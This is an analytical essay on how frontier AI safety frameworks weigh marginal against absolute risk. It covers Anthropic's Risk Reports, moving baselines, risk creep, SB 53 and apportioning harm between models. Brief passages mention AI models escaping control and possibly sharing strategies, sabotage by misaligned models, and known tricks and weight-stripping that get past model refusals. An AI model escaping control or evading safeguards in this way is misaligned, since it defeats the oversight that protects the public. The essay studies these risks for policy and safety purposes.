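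In return, Anthropic accepted new duties to explain itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must analyse the absolute risk left after its own safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. Further duties apply if it finds that the absolute, industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report must then cover:

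- how Anthropic's present and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
- what good comes from keeping the models or advancing further;
- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. If it plays a smaller role, Anthropic only has to make the extra disclosure. Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and how much marginal risk influenced the decision, so these procedures constrain it only if it judges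 both candidly.

An appendix to the policy adds commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

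The appendix doesn't cover the case where a competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such uncovered cases, but it doesn't promise to. The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help someone build a pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would not trigger them.

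### Models A and B under three frameworks

Suppose that model A crosses each company's danger threshold, and that its safeguards reduce the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 3%, the same chance he has with older public models. B's developer then releases model B, which is as useful as A but has no safeguards. The attacker can now reach 5% by using B, whatever happens to A.

Under OpenAI's framework, A is still above the threshold because B did not exist in 2021. But removing some of A's safeguards would leave the attacker's chance at 5%, so OpenAI could probably conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would have to confirm that B is unguarded, announce the change and keep A better protected than B. If B's developer later added good safeguards, A would become the attacker's easiest way to get that 5% chance unless OpenAI restored A's safeguards.

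Suppose A is dangerous because it can replace a rare specialist. Under Anthropic's policy, A still crosses the threshold after B's release, because teams limited to 2023 models could not have done the work. Anthropic plans to protect such a model at least as strongly as it already protects models that might help with known weapons. To release A with weaker safeguards because attackers could use B, Anthropic would first have to change that plan, and it would still have to report A's absolute risk. If it rated the industry-wide risk as high, it would also have to publish the comparison with B, and the board and the trust would have to approve if the comparison played a major role.

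Suppose the scenario is narrow enough that nobody could carry it out before A. Under Meta's test, A then uniquely enables the scenario, and Meta would stop development if it could not mitigate the risk. Once B is public, A no longer uniquely enables the scenario and falls out of the top tier, although its abilities haven't changed. If A had come out first, B would have been outside the top tier instead.

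A's classification therefore changes only under Meta's test. OpenAI and Anthropic would still classify A as dangerous. If OpenAI met the four conditions, it could reduce its safeguards solely for the reason that changes Meta's classification, while Anthropic would have to justify reducing its own in a report.

### How Anthropic has reported the two kinds of risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the rewritten policy, rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for the production of known chemical or biological weapons, very low for automated research, and low with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons.

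Anthropic defined marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. It defined "absolute" risk, unusually, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, the attacker would have a 3% chance of success if every model were guarded like A, but he has a 5% chance in the real world, where B is also available. This absolute measure is a good test of whether Anthropic's practices would be safe if everyone adopted them, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the actual situation is.

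For the risks from automated research and both kinds of weapon, Anthropic said in the same words that its rating described marginal risk and that it believed the rating also held for absolute risk. This is unsurprising, because if an industry made up entirely of companies like Anthropic would pose little risk, one such company will usually add little. Since the ratings were low on both measures, Anthropic didn't need to argue that its models were acceptable because others were just as dangerous. The February report therefore shows how the company defines the two measures, but not what it would do if one were low and the other high.

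Other parts of the report used other baselines. For known weapons, Anthropic described the danger as help well beyond what is on the public internet. Its evidence included the 2025 uplift trial, whose control group had internet access. Claude Opus 4's ratio in that trial was 2.53, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, because it reserves such trials for less capable models that might qualify for lighter protection.

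Anthropic also wrote that the share of an attack's damage one could reasonably attribute to AI would depend on how much AI had helped the attacker and what the attacker would have done without it. It offered no formula for calculating that share. It thought that even a modest but nontrivial increase in the risk of such an attack deserved high priority.

The report noted that publicly known tricks could get past the refusals of most AI models that lacked safety classifiers, and Anthropic gave these tricks as a reason why Claude needed classifiers. A company relying on marginal risk might have argued for weaker safeguards, since guarding Claude would achieve little if attackers could use another model.

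Anthropic also acknowledged that it may raise its own baseline. Other developers can train on its models' outputs or infer its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field, so Anthropic may be speeding up the arrival of rival models with similar dangers and weaker safeguards. It called this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. It used a marginal measure for benefits too, focusing on those it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole.

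Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published after the change to the novel-weapons threshold, again covers both absolute and marginal risk, as thezvi notes with approval. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The main changes in the report's ratings did not come from comparisons with rivals.

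Anthropic also corrected its February assessment, according to The Next Web. Its filters against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. An estimate of the risk left after safeguards is reliable only if the company knows whether those safeguards are running.

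The August report also gives rough probabilities for novel weapons, which thezvi sets out. Each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten potential attackers.

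These absolute figures don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. As thezvi objects, the chance that an attempt succeeds should depend on how much help AI gives. If a team has a 2% chance without AI and 6% with it, both figures lie within the range for success, yet AI has tripled the risk. To find the marginal risk, a reader would need a second set of estimates for a world without Anthropic's models, or without AI at all.

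### Separate documents for SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk applies to the framework that the Act requires, so a company's voluntary policy can define the term differently. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control.

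The same term therefore covers different scenarios in the two settings:

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | The most severe, such as existential threats | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold of their own | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
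| Help from older AI models | In the baseline for novel weapons, up to 2023 | Not an excuse, since foundation models don't count as sources |
| Publicly available information | No express exclusion | Excluded if available in a substantially similar form |

SB 53 may require a developer to assess an attack that could kill sixty people with a model's help, even though that falls far short of what Anthropic means by a catastrophe. A "very low" rating in a Risk Report therefore does not show that the developer has complied with the statute. Conversely, a model that repeats a published recipe might significantly help a novice and so cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, even though SB 53 would exclude the risk from that information.

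The separation also affects enforcement, because a large developer that doesn't follow its own statutory framework faces penalties under SB 53. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary but says it may serve some regulatory requirements. If only the voluntary policy requires the board and the trust to approve a marginal-risk argument, skipping that approval would probably not breach the statutory framework. A misleading public statement about how the company had decided could still violate the Act's separate rule on false statements.

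## What happens when the baseline includes other developers' models

Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.5 percentage points over the models already available. With only search engines and textbooks, the attacker's chance is 2%. Ten developers then release one model each, one after another, and each model raises the chance by another 0.4 points.

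| Release | Attacker's chance afterwards | Added to the models already available | Added to search engines and textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.4% | 0.4 points, passes | 0.4 points, passes |
| 2nd | 2.8% | 0.4 points, passes | 0.8 points, fails |
| 5th | 4% | 0.4 points, passes | 2 points, fails |
| 10th | 6% | 0.4 points, passes | 4 points, fails |

All ten releases pass against the moving baseline, even though the attacker's chance of success triples. If ten people a year make the attempt and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll rises from 200 deaths a year to 600. The second release fails against the fixed baseline.

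### How small additions build up

The limit applies to each release rather than to a period of time, so a developer that could not release a model adding 2 points could still release five in a row that add 0.4 each. Gains also add up across developers. If ten companies each add 0.4 points a year, the attacker gains 4 points a year, even though every company can truthfully say that it added little.

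A limit on the ratio eventually allows an even larger increase. If each release may multiply the attacker's chance of success by 1.2, the first adds the same 0.4 percentage points, but the tenth adds about 2, bringing his chance to 12.4%.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that if developers shift to a moving, or "post-AI", baseline, each new model may look safe as an increment while the models together become unacceptably dangerous. They still want developers to make comparisons, but also to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last of these is hard for one company, because most of the combined risk may come from models it doesn't control.

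The Frontier Model Forum calls the same effect "risk creep". Its members make such comparisons themselves, so outside critics aren't the only ones worried. The Forum adds that the baseline can rise faster if an irresponsible developer releases a risky model. Suppose the best public model gives the attacker a 3% chance, and a careful developer can't release a model that gives him 5.4% because the increase is too large. If a careless company then publishes a model that gives him 5%, the careful developer's model passes immediately, because it now adds only 0.4 percentage points.

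The rise in absolute risk across the industry may go unnoticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares the situation to a frog in slowly heating water. A developer that reports only its own increment would publish the same reassuring figure of 0.4 points every time.

The ten-release calculation assumes that defences stay the same, but they may change. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound across releases, but they also expect open-weight models to help defenders, who can adapt the models and run them on their own systems. If better screening of orders for dangerous materials halved every attacker's chance of success, the attacker's chance after the tenth release would be 3% instead of 6%. The total therefore need not rise, but a developer who looks only at increments can't tell whether it has.

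### Whether matching a careless rival adds risk

A developer can also use a moving baseline to argue for weaker safeguards on its own model. If model A's safeguards limit an attacker to a 3% chance of success, but he has a 5% chance using model B, which is equally capable and has no safeguards, A's developer might say that removing A's safeguards would not raise the attacker's chances.

Williams and colleagues argue that this is true of deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

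An attacker may not know which model would help him most. He may simply use the best-known one, or the one he already pays for. Switching usually costs little, but an open-weight model can be hard to run for someone used to a chatbot. Let s be the share of attackers who would use B if A refused them. As long as having both models gives no extra benefit, removing A's safeguards raises the average attacker's chance by:

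(1 − s) × (5% − 3%)

The increase is zero only if every attacker would switch to another developer's model. If 60% would switch, the increase is 0.8 points, or 80 more deaths a year with ten attackers.

OpenAI's framework requires it to acknowledge such a change publicly, and the acknowledgement could alert attackers who had never considered B that it has no safeguards. OpenAI could reduce this danger by not naming B, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the company's reasoning.

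Evidence on the third condition goes back to 2024, when the first version of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) appeared. The study found that people could misuse combinations of models at much higher rates than any single model, even when each was safe by itself. Models have improved greatly since those experiments, but *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) again found that frontier and open models together can pose a risk that tests of one model would miss.

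The figures change again if an attacker who had both A and B without safeguards would have a 6% chance. The table assumes that A adds nothing to B while A's safeguards are on.

| Who can use B, and what both models give him | Average chance with A's safeguards | Average chance without them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker, and both give 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| 60% of attackers, and both give 5% | 4.2% | 5% | 0.8 points |
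| Every attacker, and both give 6% | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| 60% of attackers, and both give 6% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.4 points |

A fixed baseline can also miss the risk from models used in combination. In the ten-release example, each model was a better version of the last. Suppose instead that the ten models help with ten different parts of the attack, each adding 0.4 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. An assessor who tests them one at a time against the 2023 baseline of search engines and textbooks finds a 2.4% chance each time, so every model passes. But an attacker who uses all ten has a 6% chance. To detect this, the assessor would have to test each model alongside the others that an attacker could use.

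### What a developer can know about a rival

Even if the three conditions held, A's developer would have to show that B is as capable as A and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect mistakes on both points. Companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, and a rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A rival may keep its safeguards secret for security reasons. Competitive pressure makes A's developer more likely to overrate B's abilities and underrate its protections, since both errors work in its favour.

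When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model v3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model's documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell. A rival could at least download v3.2 and test it. With a closed model, a rival can only submit questions through the service and cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

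A wrong judgement may also be hard to reverse. Suppose B's developer later wants to add safeguards, after A's developer has removed its own. By the same reasoning, safeguards on B would now achieve nothing, because an attacker could use A. Each developer can cite the other's unguarded model as a reason not to act, so the attacker keeps a 5% chance of success, although safeguards on both models would reduce it to 3%. Williams and colleagues call the general danger a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

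Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies included the systems they expected from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A's developer would then be removing safeguards because of a model that did not yet exist, and that B's developer might never release or might release only because A's developer had gone first.

### Why accidents and loss of control add up

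The case for matching a rival depends on substitution, where an attacker who can't use one model uses another to carry out the same attack. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, it is still harmful even if another chatbot gives equally bad advice to other people.

Suppose models A and B have 50 million users each. B's bad advice kills one user in a million every year, and A's safeguards prevent all such deaths. If A's developer drops its safeguards to match B, the expected toll rises from 50 deaths a year to 100. Williams and colleagues make the same point about harm to users' mental health, which more people are exposed to when a second company lowers its standards.

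Loss of control is also different, because no attacker chooses between the models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, and a second model independently has the same chance, the probability that at least one escapes is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second model nearly doubles the risk. The true figure could be lower if both developers use the same technique and it either works for both or fails for both. It could also be higher if escaped models exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse, as Williams and colleagues worry they might. B's risk is no reason to ignore A's, and subtracting it would hide half of the danger.

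### The objection that others' recklessness is no excuse

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a justification for building dangerous systems. They compare AI companies to laboratories that experiment on viruses. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. Most people would say that both should stop. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

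Biosecurity offers a partial counterexample. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

The critics also argue that because only about three to ten companies build the most advanced models, one company's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, they say, even a tenth of it is far too much.

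A reply to this argument shows that the share can be much smaller. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it prevents any later disaster, and if it isn't, everyone dies.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds such a system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
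|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total, because the harm is overdetermined: the catastrophe would probably have happened without it. The critics' arithmetic is therefore wrong, but the example supports their main complaint. Any one of the three can say that withdrawing would lower the risk by only 2.88 points, yet if all three withdrew, it would fall by 89.28 points, more than ten times the sum of their marginal risks.

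The result depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that each developer's risk is very high. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, three developers would together pose a risk of 2.97%. The third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly the one-third share that the critics expected.

The example also assumes that only the first powerful system matters. If any unsafe system would be fatal, even one that came second or third, the third developer would add 5.6 points. And it assumes that a new competitor doesn't make the others less careful. If competition from the third developer lowered everyone's chance of making a safe system from 10% to 8%, the total would be 91.3% and the third developer would add 4.9 points.

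A developer could also lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the third has a 40% chance of making its system safe while the other two still have 10%. If all three are equally fast, the chance of catastrophe is 79.4%, which is 7 points lower than with two developers. People who defend working at such a company often believe something like this, that their involvement improves the odds. That is a stronger claim than saying it makes little difference. It also depends on the company's judgement of its own abilities, and every company in the race has a reason to judge them generously.

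### What a fixed baseline can waste

The critics' position also has a drawback. Suppose B's developer publishes B's weights, so that every attacker can run the model and nobody can withdraw it. If A's developer sets its safeguards using a fixed baseline, it must keep A's filters on, because A still adds 3 points to an attacker's chance of success over search engines and textbooks alone. But attackers can use B, so their chance is 5% whether or not A refuses them. The filters prevent no attacks, but they may turn away vaccine researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's.

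The Frontier Model Forum gives two further objections to a baseline frozen at a past date. The first is that such a baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards, and companies might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. The second is that it ignores changes in the real world, including some unrelated to AI.

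The objection about a changing world is easier to answer than the other one. An assessor can assume the attacker has only the tools available in 2023 but faces today's defences. If better screening halves every attacker's chance of success, the baseline falls from 2% to 1% and the chance with A falls from 5% to 2.5%, so A adds 1.5 percentage points instead of 3. The assessor has then recorded a real fall in danger without including any rival's model in the baseline. By contrast, when B's release reduces A's marginal risk to zero, it doesn't make anyone safer.

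The objection about wasted safeguards is stronger, but mainly for open-weight rivals that attackers can use in practice. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced groups. They add that such a group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for less skilled users. The share of attackers who can switch to B may therefore start low and grow.

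The timing of B's release also matters. Semafor reported in August 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Suppose A comes out six months before B, an equally capable open-weight model, and A's safeguards reduce the chance that an attack succeeds from 5% to 3%. If there are five attempts in those six months and each success kills 1,000 people, the safeguards save 100 lives on average. A comparison made after B's release would put their value at zero.

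### Releases that developers have compared with existing models

Developers have already used moving baselines to decide whether to publish weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, since an attacker could do the same, and then compared them with other open- and closed-weight models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which had not reached the company's "High" threshold for biology. OpenAI defines that threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, so the comparison with o3 also tied the decision to a fixed baseline.

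*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026) explained why the company had published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the main question was whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained the models further to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk.

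The company called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use, for example because it handles images and sound as well as text. This addresses one weakness in the argument about matching a rival, since two models may contain the same information while one is much easier for an attacker to use.

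Z.AI was more cautious with its open-weight model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company cited the danger of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and kept closed. Before a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October, he had written that there was little sign of greater harm more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. He concluded that releasing Mythos openly in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By the end of October he still largely held this view but was nervous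 about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the turbulence he expected.

If Lambert is right about the two models' abilities, the developer of another equally capable model can now claim that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of cyberattacks. It could claim this whether GLM-5.3 turns out to be nearly harmless or very damaging, because a moving baseline includes whatever harm GLM-5.3 causes.

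These were all decisions about releasing new models, not about loosening the safeguards on old ones. DeepSeek has now written such a comparison into a general rule. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company published the policy on 3 December, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A longer Chinese article, Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately in each area:

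| Tier | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek also analyses how close it comes to "red lines", applies strict mitigations and gets its ethics committee's approval |
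| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | DeepSeek also shows a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

The moving baseline here determines how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and the red lines limit what it may publish. This would help with the ten releases at the start. Each of those models is better than the last, so if all ten were open-weight, each would be in L2 or L3 when it came out. A red line at a 4% chance of success would stop the series by the fifth release, even though that model adds only 0.4 points.

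The lowest tier depends more on what other companies do. If a careless developer published an open-weight model that gave attackers a 6% chance, a DeepSeek model that gave them 5.9% would fall into L1. It would still have to pass the ordinary safety evaluations, but it would no longer need the red-line analysis and committee approval required from L2 upwards.

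## Other ways to count when several models would each be enough

In the running example, model A or model B alone raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%, and having both leaves it at 5%.

| | B released | B withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A released | 5% | 5% |
| A withheld | 5% | 2% |

Once both models are out, either developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing. But withdrawing both would lower the attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points, or 300 deaths a year in the earlier calculation. An assessor who includes each model in the other's baseline attributes none of those deaths to either model.

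### Whether it is wrong to do what someone else would do anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The essay, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could give the same excuse.

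Glover treats acts that make a tiny difference separately from acts that make none. To show that tiny differences count, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each eating one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it. A developer therefore can't dismiss a release's contribution to harm because it adds only 0.4 points.

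The principle doesn't help with the scientist, because the weapons get made whatever he does. Glover therefore looks for side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and his refusal may make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues. Some side effects are "spirals", in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it, as when people sell a falling currency. A model release that pushes rivals to release sooner could start one. But Glover admits that side effects aren't always enough to make taking the job wrong. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do no harm by taking it. Glover also rejects refusing just to avoid personal involvement, whatever the consequences, since other people may suffer as a result.

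Glover also considers fairness. He sees no real unfairness in not voting, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas someone who won't help push a car makes the others push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, replies that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. On that view, a developer that skips safeguards its rivals pay for does something wrong even if the total risk stays the same.

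Parfit (1984) answered more directly in *Reasons and Persons*, proposing that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter changed whether the man died, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

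Parfit then needed a rule for who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had no part in the killing. He therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the 3 points that A and B add, that group is their two developers, and it excludes a company whose model was no use to the attacker.

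Parfit noticed that there is sometimes no single smallest group. If the attacker needs help from any two of models A, B and C, withdrawing any two would stop him, so three different pairs qualify. The NESS test from tort law avoids this difficulty and counts all three models.

### Parfit's objection to his own view

The leading objection came from Parfit himself. In an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, withdrew the claim that each gunman acts wrongly because of what the two do together. He still thought that the pair had acted wrongly. But if one judges by consequences, with all the facts known, neither man had, because neither shortened the victim's life. Whether each deserves blame is a separate question, which depends on what he believed and intended:

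- If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill, and each is as guilty as a successful murderer.
- If they agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly when he agreed, because he made it likely that the other would fire.
- If there was no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, the consequences gave neither a reason to hold back. Their motives might still deserve blame.

Developers are rarely certain what their rivals will do. Parfit argues that if there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back, and holding back has no downside, each person should do it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B's developer will withhold B. Withholding A then lowers the attacker's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points on average, or 30 deaths a year. But withholding A usually has a downside, such as lost revenue or lost benefits to users. Parfit notes that even a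 small downside changes the problem, because each person then has to predict what the others will do.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, tries to defend the original view by arguing that one can judge an act by the harm a set of acts does without holding that merely taking part matters in itself. The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's view and suggests that whether the people involved acted wrongly depends on their intentions.

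The objection is strong against blaming a single developer who had good reason to think its release made no difference, but much weaker against counting the harm of the set. Even in the draft, Parfit accepts that the pair could have brought about a better outcome, and a regulator deciding how much risk to allow needs to know how much better that outcome could have been.

### Charging the models jointly

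The simplest way to count that harm is to compare the world with both models to the world with neither:

P(harm, both models) − P(harm, neither model) = 5% − 2% = 3 points

Under this *joint rule*, the assessor attributes 3 points to A and B together and doesn't divide the points between them. The assessor needs only two estimates, which a trial can supply by giving one group all the leading models and the other only search engines and textbooks. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came close to this, because its model group could use several companies' models.

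A single developer can do the calculation but can't do much with the answer, because it can't withdraw B. The rule better suits a regulator, or an industry body whose members can all accept a condition at once.

The joint figure is unfair to careful developers. Suppose A's safeguards hold the attacker to 3%, while B has none and gives him 5%. The joint figure is still 3 points, with or without A's safeguards. It is also unfair to late entrants. If A was already public when B came out, B's developer becomes jointly responsible for a figure that its release didn't change.

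### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a group's output among its members. To apply it to models, the assessor imagines adding them one at a time, records what each one adds, and averages each model's additions over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 points | 0 points |
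| B, then A | 0 points | 3 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

The shares always add up to the joint total, and the order of release doesn't affect them. The method also handles unequal models. Suppose an older public model gives the attacker 3% by itself but adds nothing when A or B is also available. All three models can supply the first point above 2%, so each gets a third of it. Only A and B can supply the other two points, so each gets one. The older model's share is therefore 0.33 points, and A and B get 1.33 each.

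Each model's share shrinks as more equal models are released. With a third model equal to A and B, each gets 1 point, and with ten equal models each gets 0.3. A regulator that allowed at most 1 point per model would reject A if it were the only such model (3 points) but pass it after two rivals had copied it. A company could get the same result by releasing A in three nearly identical versions. The regulator could prevent that by calculating shares for companies instead of models, but real competitors would still reduce A's share.

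A more basic problem is that the share doesn't show what a decision would change. Parfit attacked equal shares with an example in which four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform, equal division credits each with twenty lives, which suggests that the fifth should join. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining would save no one and leave the ten others to die. The Shapley value also credits each of the five with twenty lives.

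Similarly, withholding A would remove no harm if B stays public and 3 points if B is gone, so A's share of 1.5 points doesn't measure the effect of withholding it. The share can also be too low to use in a decision. If A and B each supplied a different essential step, so that neither helped without the other, their Shapley values would still be 1.5 points each, but withholding either would remove all 3. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (benthams, 2026) makes this point about two people who can save two lives only by acting together, arguing that each should count two lives rather than one.

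The Shapley value is therefore better for dividing costs than for deciding whether to release a model. An insurer could use it to set premiums, or a government could use it to split the cost of better screening for dangerous materials. Either would need access to every developer's models and an estimate for every combination of them. Two models have four combinations, including the one with neither, and ten models have 1,024. The late entrant may also object that it is charged for 1.5 points although its release added no danger, while A's charge falls from 3 points to 1.5 because somebody copied it.

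### Charging each model in full

With a fixed baseline of search engines and textbooks, A and B each get 3 points, for a total of 6, although the attacker's chance rose by only 3. This double counting is no objection if the figures are for judging conduct. Parfit wrote that blame is not a fixed quantity to share out, and that two murderers of one victim do not each deserve half the blame. But double counting is a problem if the figures set payments, because a fund that charged developers $100 million per point would collect $600 million for a danger that it prices at $300 million.

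Any developer can use this rule without knowing anything about its rivals, because it only has to compare its own model with the old tools. The rule can burden a late entrant, which may have to keep filters even though they stop no attacks, since B's weights are already public.

The next table compares the rules when A and B are equally dangerous and when only A has safeguards. The first row shows the moving baseline for comparison.

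| Rule | Neither model has safeguards | Only A has safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 2 points |
| Joint rule | 3 points together | 3 points together |
| Shapley value | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 0.5, B 2.5 |
| Fixed baseline | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 3 |

If A's developer removes its safeguards, A's figure triples under the Shapley value and the fixed baseline but stays at zero under the moving baseline. A company judged by the moving baseline therefore has no reason to be more careful than its most reckless rival.

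### A limit that releases use up

A regulator could also set a *cumulative limit* on how much all releases together may add to the baseline. Suppose it sets the baseline at 2% and the limit at 2 percentage points. In the earlier example of ten models that add 0.4 points each, the first five would reach the limit, and the regulator would reject the sixth.

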